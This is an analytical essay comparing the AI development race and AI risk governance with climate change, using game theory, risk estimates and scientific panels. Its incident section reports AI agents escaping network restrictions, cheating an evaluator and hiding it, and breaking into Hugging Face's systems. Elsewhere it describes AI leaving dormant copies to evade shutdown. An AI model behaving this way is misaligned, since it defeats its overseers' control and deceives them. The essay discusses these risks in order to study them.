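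The catastrophe term is the same on both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. But the winner can expect to gain only if *πV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy despite expecting a net loss. With *I* = 10, *π* = 0.9 and *D* = 1,000, players race once the prize *V* exceeds about 11, but the winner can expect to gain only if it exceeds about 122. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to about 233 and leaves the first unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring the players.

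Good intentions make matters worse in this model. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has a 92% chance of being safe and its rival's only 90%. Going first then seems to avoid an expected loss of 2% of *D*, or 20, as well as winning the prize. The more the developer fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to win. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Each has justified moving fast by claiming to be safer than his rivals, which cannot be true of all three. The nearest environmental equivalent is a gas company that defends drilling by saying that its fuel keeps dirtier coal off the market.

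Tan compares going first with going second but leaves out the possibility that nobody goes. Any agreement to hold back would depend on that possibility.

### Why the number of players matters

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), first circulated in 2020, was an early attempt to model cooperation in AI research. It concerned ethics guidelines. At least 84 sets existed by 2020, and they seemed to have little effect. The model has 100 researchers sorted at random into groups, such as laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with the same resources and decides whether to follow a norm, which uses up some of those resources. Unless enough members of a group follow the norm, everyone in the group risks losing some or all of what they have. Researchers then tend to copy whoever is doing better.

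Suppose that each researcher starts with 1, following the norm reduces this by 0.1, and a group's failure brings a 50% chance of losing everything. In a group that succeeds, followers of the norm end up with 0.9 and the others with 1. In a group that fails, they can expect 0.4 and 0.5. Within any group, ignoring the norm therefore leaves a researcher better off by 0.1. The norm can spread only if its followers belong to successful groups more often than other people do. In a group of one, a follower always succeeds and gets 0.9, while anyone else fails and can expect 0.5. In a very large group, one person's choice has almost no effect on whether the group succeeds, so each person does better by ignoring the norm.

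LaCroix and Mohseni simulated groups of up to 20 and found that cooperation did best when groups were small, following the norm took little sacrifice, members thought failure likely and damaging, and only a small share of members had to comply. They therefore advised starting with a few modest, voluntary commitments in individual laboratories and professional bodies, and were doubtful about universal declarations such as the one UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was then preparing.

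That advice does not carry over well to catastrophic risk, because a careless frontier laboratory could harm everyone, not only itself as a careless group does in the model. The relevant group is therefore all frontier developers together. Nearly all of them must comply because this is a weakest-link problem, which is the hardest case in the model. The model also has no prize for coming first. The one encouraging point is that there are few frontier developers.

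*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing for the prize of reaching AGI first. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but takes longer. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

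In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm's rivals are racing, and that if there is a catastrophe, "whether they're in the market or not, they're affected anyway". This is the same as Tan's cancellation, except that here crowding in the market also produces the danger.

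One result that sets AI apart from pollution is the effect of limiting resources. Power stations emit less when they get less coal. Giving AI firms less money or computing power always delays AGI, but may also make it more dangerous. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms can afford both speed and safety. Once the market passes the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A cap on compute could therefore help or harm, depending on how many firms are competing.

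The second result is more hopeful. A firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should cause its rivals to slow down too, since they have less to fear from it. In fishing, restraint has the opposite effect, because a boat that stays in port leaves more fish for the others to catch. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a similar benefit in a publicly funded AGI project that puts safety first. They also offer a kinder explanation of why executives demand regulation while spending billions on the race, which is that common rules would free them from having to cut corners.

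These results assume that money spent on safety does nothing to speed up a firm's development. Because of the safety-capability paradox, safety spending may slow a firm less than the results assume.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to measure AI against climate change directly. The paper, which first appeared in 2025, lists five conditions for a failure of coordination:

- Several independent actors make their own decisions.
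- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
- Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

The third and fourth conditions define a prisoner's dilemma for any number of players, and together they imply that the only equilibrium of a single round is for everyone to race. In earlier versions of the paper, Dasdan also claimed to prove that this failure would last. The November 2026 revision withdraws the claim of proof and treats lasting failure as a hypothesis.

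Dasdan grades ten problems on five scales based on these conditions, from low (10 points) to extreme (10,000), and takes the geometric mean. Advanced AI scores 3,981 and climate change 1,000. This fourfold gap comes from only three steps on the scales, two for the strength of the incentive to defect and one for the difficulty of enforcement. Each step multiplies the score by about 1.6, and the grades are one person's judgement. Dasdan also concedes that AI may be an assurance problem, or stag hunt, in which case the third condition fails.

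### Whether the problem gets easier with time

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most global problems of this kind start as prisoner's dilemmas and turn into stag hunts. At first, each fishing boat gains by overfishing. But the reward for overfishing shrinks as the stock declines, and boats that meet every season can punish the ones that cheat. Eventually a healthy fishery is worth more to each boat than a last big catch. On this account, climate change follows the same course as its damage mounts, and diplomats mainly need to gain time and build trust until the game becomes a stag hunt.

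The post gives three reasons why the race to AGI will not change in this way. Using an AI capability does not deplete it, and a lead may even grow. The race may have only one decisive round, if the first to reach AGI can lock in its advantage. And a rival's progress, or its poor safety culture, is much harder to observe than a lack of fish. Defecting therefore stays just as rewarding until the end of the race. In a mature fishery, the outcome that is best for humanity is also best for each player, but in the AI race each player has an option that is better for itself, even under an agreement that is ideal for humanity.

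The contrast makes the environmental cases look better than they are. Fishers off Newfoundland had nearly wiped out the cod by the time Canada closed the fishery in 1992, so the game may change too late. Climate change also works somewhat differently from a fishery, because a coal-fired power station earns as much in a hotter world as in a cooler one. As damage mounts, each tonne of emissions that a country cuts is worth more, but most of that benefit still goes to other countries, and a small country may be tempted to free ride however bad the damage gets. The fall in the price of solar and wind power has helped more, and the damage had little to do with it.

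The point about repeated rounds is stronger, and Dasdan supplies a formula for testing it. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma agree to hold back in every round until one of them is caught racing, after which both race for ever. The agreement holds if

*G* / *v* ≤ *ψδ* / (1 − *δ*)

where *G* is what a player gains by cheating for one round, *v* is what cooperation is worth to it in each round, *ψ* is the chance that the other side detects the cheating, and *δ* is the weight that players put on the next round compared with this one. With the payoffs in the first table, *G* is 4 − 3 = 1 and *v* is 3 − 2 = 1. If detection is certain, the players need to give the next round only half the weight of the present one. If they would detect just one case of cheating in ten, *δ* must be at least 0.91.

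Countries have been negotiating over emissions for decades and expect to go on, so *δ* can be high, as can *ψ*, because power stations are hard to hide. In the AI race, any round might be the last. If there is a 30% chance that somebody wins outright before the next round, *δ* cannot be higher than 0.7, and the agreement holds only if the players would detect at least 43% of cheating. This calculation leaves out the winner's prize, which adds to the temptation to cheat.

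The race to build AI has had many rounds so far, with developers releasing new models every few months that their rivals can test. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds that cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If so, an agreement would become harder to keep as AGI comes closer. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. Its model begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and repeated play, surprise weapons and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse.

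### What the players believe about the risk

*Why AGI is not like climate change* raises the objection to its own argument that winning the race is valuable only if the winner keeps control of the AI it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If the danger is great enough, winning is worth less and the game becomes a stag hunt after all, meaning that each competitor does best by cooperating if the others do.

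Abraham and colleagues show where the change happens using a model in which two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of *c*, assuming that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%.

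| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared cost of 10: normal pace** | 60 | 34 |
| **Shared cost of 10: accelerate** | 66 | 50 |
| **Shared cost of 30: normal pace** | 60 | 14 |
| **Shared cost of 30: accelerate** | 46 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 30, a country does best by matching its rival, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other at a cost of 16, which is the 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of being first multiplied by the difference of 80 between first and second place.

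The right-hand column shows why Tan reaches such a different conclusion. When the rival accelerates, the country bears *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out, as Tan argues, and accelerating is better by 16 at either cost. The danger can deter a country only in the left-hand column, where the rival is holding back. Tan acknowledges this difference but replies that the race has already begun, as if Rousseau's hunters had already gone after the hares, and that each side should expect the other to accelerate. The models therefore use the same arithmetic but differ in what each side expects of the other.

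A greater danger also reduces how much a country needs to trust its rival. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is greater than 16 divided by the shared cost, *c*. It needs to be more than 80% confident when *c* is 20, but only more than 16% confident when *c* is 100. A greater danger that both sides recognize therefore makes an agreement easier to start as well as more valuable.

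A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the same idea in terms of probability. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad for a player as winning would be good, the race is a stag hunt whenever the chance that the winner loses control is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%. The essay replies to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a treaty on AI fanciful and called climate treaties "a dramatically easier problem". These calculations suggest that an AI treaty could in one respect be easier, because two powers that both fear a catastrophe enough have no wish to cheat on each other, whereas a small country can be fully convinced about climate change and still prefer to let others cut emissions.

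An agreement not to race can fail if just one side thinks the danger is small. Suppose each side thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 1%. The first would keep the agreement, but the second would rather race. Knowing this, the first does better by racing too. Biologists can settle a disagreement about fish stocks by counting fish, but nobody can settle this one by counting. Abraham and colleagues therefore make cooperation depend on a shared assessment of the danger and on some way for each side to check what the other is doing.

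People may also weigh the outcomes differently from the essay. One reader commented that AI might allow a leader to escape ageing and live almost indefinitely, which would make winning far more valuable to that person. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the essay's model, how bad losing would be does not affect whether a player would keep an agreement that its rival was keeping. But it does make misplaced trust more harmful, so a government that feared losing would want more assurance before it held back.

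Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states have underestimated the danger by considering only one kind. Besides a takeover by AI, they list the misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, a preventive war started by a state that fears losing the race, a breakdown of institutions under repeated shocks, and a gradual handover of power to machines. These risks depend on different assumptions, so a government that dismisses one still has to consider the others. In the RAND model, each of these risks raises *c*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else, which would lower the prize. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think that no state faces such an opponent yet and that states can influence each other's choices. Their case is plausible, but it depends on estimates of the risks that a confident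 government could reject.

### When competitors agree to slow down

The law may also forbid the agreement that would get companies out of the race. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Players in a stag hunt would be expected to reassure each other this way. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

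The plaintiffs claim that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. As evidence that the coordination began earlier, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A game theorist would read the same statement as a description of a collective action problem rather than as evidence of a conspiracy.

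According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself or ask the government for regulation, and object only to a private agreement between companies. If they are right about the law, companies may slow down alone, at a serious competitive disadvantage, or wait for the government to act, but may not agree among themselves to slow down in the meantime.

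Companies that would like to fix prices are also in a prisoner's dilemma, since each can gain by undercutting the others. There is good reason for antitrust law to keep them in it, because their customers benefit. With a safety agreement, outsiders would benefit from cooperation. But a court may struggle to distinguish such an agreement from price fixing, because a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newcomers and save them money. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns against leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

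Governments can remove this obstacle, in line with Ostrom's condition that they respect users' right to organise. Since 1934, for example, American law has given fishers a limited exemption that lets them catch and sell fish jointly. Amodei anticipated the difficulty in his essay and asked the US government to mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them. Even with an exemption, a pact among four American companies would not bind their Chinese competitors.

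## How the harm builds up, and whether it can be seen in time

Rivals agree on restraint more easily when they can watch the danger grow, as climate negotiators can. Whether AI developers will ever be able to do the same depends on how the harm would come about.

### The two causal chains

| Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Power stations, cars and farms emit greenhouse gases | A developer trains a model |
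| The concentration of those gases in the air rises | The model reaches the world through deployment, publication or theft, or breaks out of a test |
| The planet warms | People misuse the model or lose control of it |
| Heat, drought and rising seas do damage | Harm follows, anywhere from a nuisance to a catastrophe |

Scientists can put a number on nearly every step in the left-hand column. Carbon dioxide made up about 280 parts per million of the air before industrialisation and makes up more than 420 now. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so one year's emissions add almost 0.02°C. In the right-hand column, only the first step has a good measure, which is the compute used in training.

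Damage from climate change depends on emissions that have been building up for two centuries, so a country that emits 5% too much this year can emit 5% less next year and leave the climate in almost the same state. But if a laboratory skimps on testing a model in March and that model causes a catastrophe, extra testing in April cannot make up for it. Offsets and multi-year averages work well enough in climate policy but would make no sense as safety rules for AI, which have to hold every day, like the rules for aircraft.

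Some sources of AI risk do accumulate, though. Published or stolen copies of a model stay in circulation, much as carbon dioxide stays in the air. Risk also adds up over time, so a 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 26% over 30 years.

Regulators can measure a chimney's emissions, but they have no agreed way to measure dangerous AI capability, and experts have misjudged it in both directions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its weaker performance on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Yet in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at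 cybersecurity. Because a model that is mediocre overall can still be dangerous at one task, AI rules need to be triggered by tests of particular abilities, and somebody has to keep updating those tests.

AI also leaves less time to act than climate change does. Le Poidevin, reporting on the July 2026 findings of a UN scientific panel on AI, writes that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, if negotiators spent three years on a treaty, AI systems would be able to do tasks 35 to 500 times as complex as when the talks began. Over the same three years, the carbon dioxide in the air would increase by about 2%. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers wait for reliable data and the technology has changed by the time they get it. An AI treaty would therefore need technical limits that officials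 could revise without reopening the whole text, and emergency powers agreed in advance.

Finally, people who misuse AI look for ways around safeguards, and a capable AI system might too, whereas carbon dioxide does not adapt to the measures taken against it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates two cases that need different responses. *Accidental* loss of control comes from the way systems are connected, for example when many AI agents compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. It stops when somebody breaks the connection, so Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers like the ones that halt trading in a falling stock market. In *adversarial* loss of control, the system works against the response. It might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and start again once the emergency seemed to be over. For this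 case, Gruetzemacher proposes measures that escalate from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies.

Engineers who design a sea wall can rely on flood records, because the sea behaves the same way whether or not there is a wall. An AI safeguard's record is weaker evidence, because a safeguard that contained a less capable model may still fail against one that can work out what the safeguard does.

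### Where the chains are more alike

The environmental analogy fits better if an AI catastrophe would be gradual. Most writing on the subject describes a sudden takeover, which Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the *decisive* hypothesis. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms from AI weaken economies and governments until a modest shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may do irreversible damage.

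The mechanism has four stages: a small disturbance occurs, it spreads through connected systems, feedback amplifies it, and the whole system changes abruptly once it passes a threshold. An electricity grid can fail this way when one power station goes down and overloads its neighbours. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance, and provoke more resistance, until its democratic institutions collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where harms of this kind, including propaganda, cyberattacks and economic disruption, occur together.

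The last stage corresponds to a climate *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a change reinforces itself, as when melting permafrost releases greenhouse gas that causes more melting. Climate scientists can look for tipping points in the record of past climates, but nobody has a record of earlier societies that AI destabilised. Propaganda and job losses also have no common unit, so a government could not set a budget for them as it can for carbon. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the thresholds to other work. The accumulative hypothesis does imply that ordinary laws on fraud, privacy and surveillance would also help to prevent a catastrophe.

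The closest match may be the gradual loss of human influence. People could depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off. Gruetzemacher classes this as accidental loss of control. Even if no system resisted, shutting AI down would become harder every year, as giving up fossil fuels did while the world built more cars and power stations.

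Both dangers may also be irreversible. Gruetzemacher uses a definition under which regaining control of an AI system is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". A melted ice sheet would take thousands of years to grow back, so its loss is also practically irreversible, but people would survive and could move inland. Irreversibility is a reason to act early in both cases, because a government that waits for better information may lose the chance to use it.

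### Fat tails and unlimited losses

Since nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, the choice of policy depends partly on how to treat disasters of unknown probability. Climate economists have argued about this since Martin Weitzman published his work on *fat tails*. A probability distribution has a fat tail if outcomes become only slowly less likely as they become more extreme. The death tolls of wars have a fat tail, since the worst wars killed thousands of times as many people as a typical war, whereas human height has thin tails and nobody is three times as tall as the average.

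Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that limited knowledge can by itself raise the estimated chance of extreme outcomes. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve and researchers know its average and spread. The chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the average is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If they know the average but have to estimate the spread from only three observations, the true spread may be much wider than their estimate, and the chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations above the average rises to about 1 in 130. Climate scientists have a similar problem with extreme warming, because they have few comparable episodes to learn from.

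A fat tail can upset a cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 100, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and every further tenfold increase in the loss is ten times less likely. Each loss then adds 0.1 to the expected loss. An analyst who stops counting at a loss of one million gets a total of 0.6, one who stops at a billion gets 0.9, and if losses have no upper limit, the total is infinite. If each tenfold increase were a hundred times less likely instead, the total would be about 0.11 whether the analyst stopped at a million, stopped at a billion or never stopped.

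Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns situations like the first one, where a remote chance of ruin can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In a passage quoted in Devanney's *Where Marty Weitzman Went Wrong*, Weitzman draws the fairly modest conclusion that economists should admit their estimates "might conceivably be arbitrarily inaccurate", depending on what they assume about damage at high temperatures and where they cut off the tail of the probability distribution. Devanney thinks even this goes too far, since it amounts to calling the estimates useless.

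The climate economist William Nordhaus points out that the expected loss becomes infinite only if fat tails combine with unlimited exposure. He also objects to what the theorem implies about spending. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports his calculation that, under the theorem, the world should be willing to pay $10 trillion to remove a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That values the world at $10²⁴, roughly ten billion years of its present output. People were then spending perhaps $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. Empirical tests have not settled the matter. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found that two of three climate models did not support the theorem, and that the third supported it only when the future counted nearly as much as the present. When they analyzed many published estimates, they could not reject the theorem.

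People worried about AI mostly don't need the theorem, though it seems to suit a risk whose probabilities are so poorly known. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the expected toll is 80 million lives, which is enough to justify expensive precautions in an ordinary expected-value calculation. The theorem makes a difference only when the chance is tiny, and in that case Nordhaus's asteroid example is a serious objection.

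The precautions may have fat tails too. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, call these dangers "response risks". Spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming would return quickly. Fear of a global catastrophe could also lead governments to set up mass surveillance or abuse emergency powers, which is at least as likely with AI as with climate change. Weitzman's modest advice still applies: anyone who publishes a cost-benefit analysis of AI should say how they treated the worst outcomes.

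### How the risks compare in size

Climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction, according to the researcher John Halstead, who wrote a report of several hundred pages on the question. *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* gives his best guess of the indirect risk of an existential catastrophe as about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.)

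Under current policies, Halstead expects about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, with a 1 in 20 chance of more than 3.5°C and a chance well below 1% of more than 6°C. Even at 4°C, he expects the world to produce more food than today, because farming keeps improving. He thinks farming would survive 9.5°C, which is about the most warming that burning all the fossil fuels could cause. Most tipping points look too weak to change this. Thawing permafrost, for instance, would add about 0.1°C at the high end. The main exception is a change in cloud cover that might bring around 13°C of warming, which Halstead considers extremely unlikely.

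Beard and Kemp think we should ask how much climate change adds to the total risk, alongside war, disease and political breakdown, and that it is a mistake to ask whether climate change is an existential risk. They argue that 3°C of warming could be manageable in a cooperative world and catastrophic in one full of conflict and mistrust. They also say scientists have neglected the worst cases. IPCC reports mention warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood warrants, partly because diplomats have focused on the 1.5°C and 2°C targets and partly because industry attacks have made climate scientists cautious.

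These objections count more against people who ask only whether the Earth would stay habitable than against Halstead, whose figure is for indirect risk. But no model covers every step from drought through migration and war to the collapse of civilisation, so the figure of 1 in 100,000 is a judgement. The disagreement is about whether modest direct damage can set off a much larger political disaster. If it can, climate change would also add to the danger from AI, because mistrustful governments at war would be worse at restraining AI.

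Estimates of the risk from AI are usually far higher than those for climate change and are based on less evidence. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also uses 1 in 1,000 for climate change, and concludes that hurrying to build superintelligent AI to escape other dangers would be a mistake, because a year's delay would add a little to the risk from climate change and nuclear war but reduce the risk from AI by much more.

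The difference in size changes the argument for action. Halstead estimates that the risk of extinction from climate change amounts to about 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive. According to the summary of his report, heat could plausibly cause a million extra deaths a year, or 75 million by the end of the century. The case for cutting emissions therefore hardly depends on extinction, unless one also counts the future generations who would never be born. Warning signs matter more to the case for restraining frontier AI, which depends heavily on events that have never happened.

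### The Hugging Face incident and the ozone hole

The most important warning so far came between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that the agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got past network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

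The models were trying to do well on the test. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, they inferred that they could find the answers on Hugging Face's systems, and attacked those systems from 11 to 13 July with tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. IAPS calls this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions.

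The UN panel considers the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a possible route to loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident*, quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, on three conditions that had long worried researchers and were all present: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it do so. The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

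The ozone hole is the standard example of an environmental warning that worked. In 1974, two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by a third or more. Governments agreed on a treaty two years later, before chemists had finished proving that CFCs caused the hole.

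The Hugging Face incident resembles the discovery of the ozone hole in some ways. Researchers had predicted the behaviour, and it appeared in a real system before it did great harm. But the ozone hole was a measured loss of the thing people wanted to protect. A single station was enough to find it, and anyone with the right instrument could check it. The Hugging Face incident shows that a mechanism exists, but not how far the world is from a catastrophe. The panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every pattern. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists four stages of such behaviour. AI systems have now broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own confinement, but a full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside remain hypothetical.

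People also disagree about what the incident is evidence of. Many security specialists blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Many safety researchers consider it an alignment failure and blame the training, which they say gave the agents the wrong goals. The panel accepts both explanations and considers the second more worrying. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods of control would have prevented this attack, and they would put additional money into control before alignment, although they add that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. The disagreement matters for policy because security standards and liability would do much to prevent similar incidents if negligence was the main cause, but no existing standard would be enough if the training was.

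Kapoor and Narayanan see some good news in the incident. They say it supports their "continuity hypothesis", because the behaviour came to light while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from doing serious harm. The public still reacted fiercely. This is encouraging, but the sample is biased because it excludes any agent that hid successfully. The panel warns that more capable systems may be better at concealing what they do. A developer that trains its models until the bad behaviour disappears from tests may have removed the behaviour or only the evidence of it. Ozone monitoring did not have this problem, because the readings could not improve while the ozone layer got worse.

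A warning also has to persuade people. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that words like "rogue" make the agents sound human and obscure the important issues. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as AI "civilizations", critics complained that this distracted from OpenAI's poor security. Fortune accepted their point about accountability but thought the comparison helped people without technical training understand why the attack mattered. The ozone hole needed less interpretation, because satellite maps showed it as a dark patch over Antarctica.

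### Preventing the harm or preparing for it

If warnings may come late or not at all, societies could also prepare for prevention to fail. In climate policy, *mitigation* means cutting emissions, and *adaptation* means reducing the damage from whatever warming happens, for example with sea walls or hardier crops. *Power Couple?* (2026) summarises the debate over how the two interact. The cheaper it is to adapt, the less a country gains from cutting emissions, so some economists fear that adaptation will become an excuse for polluting. Others reply that countries need both, since some warming is now unavoidable and no preparations would be enough for unlimited warming.

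The AI equivalent of adaptation is *societal resilience*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, to make it harder to build a virus with AI's help, and planning responses to cyberattacks. The report calls existing efforts "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can depend on aligning every model or on keeping models out of the wrong hands.

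One reason for the neglect is free riding. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it leaves developers poorly prepared for the failure of their own safeguards. This problem is worse for AI than for the climate. A town has good reason to build a sea wall because the wall protects the town that paid for it, and a hospital has the same reason to keep paper records in case its computers fail. But DNA screening protects everyone and works poorly if one supplier refuses to take part, which makes it another weakest-link problem.

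Gruetzemacher argues that building resilience is politically easier than pausing AI development and can begin at once. Some measures would help people regain control, for example by letting them shut down power plants physically, in a way no software can override. Others, such as food reserves, medicine supplies and spare generating capacity, would make an emergency shutdown less harmful. Officials who expect a shutdown to kill thousands of people will hesitate to order one, so stockpiles could indirectly help stop a dangerous system.

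Businesses are now making AI harder to shut down. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, faster than anyone is learning to guard against the risks. Each power grid or water system that cannot run without AI makes switching it off more disruptive.

Resilience also requires survivors, a limit that rarely matters for climate adaptation. People can adapt to a hotter world, but no stockpile helps after extinction. Resilience is therefore useful against the worst outcomes only if it stops a smaller failure from growing.

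The worry about excuses also applies to AI. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. The money could do a lot of good, but it is a little like an oil company paying for sea walls while it keeps drilling. Some of the defences will also need advanced AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) gives the example of using AI to defend computer networks against AI-assisted attacks, which would make the defenders more dependent on the technology they are guarding against.

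## Scientific panels: from climate assessment to AI assessment

Governments that disagree about the size of a danger will find it hard to agree on a response. On climate change, governments rely on the IPCC to set out what scientists know. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed a similar body for AI. Two international assessments of AI now exist, though neither works quite like the IPCC.

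### How the IPCC writes a report

The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. It does no research of its own. Its authors, who are unpaid, read what other scientists have published and judge how strong the evidence is. A report goes through four stages:

1. The member governments meet and approve an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of 34 scientists, elected by the governments, chooses among them. For the seventh assessment, now in preparation, it chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees.
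3. The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second draft to experts and governments. They have to answer every comment.
4. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. A sentence stays only if no government objects, and the authors can refuse wording that conflicts with the full report.

The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who addressed 78,007 comments. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

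Line-by-line approval lets governments change the summary for political reasons. In 2014 they removed charts that sorted countries' emissions by income, because the charts had implications for who should cut most, though the charts stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it at the next climate negotiation.

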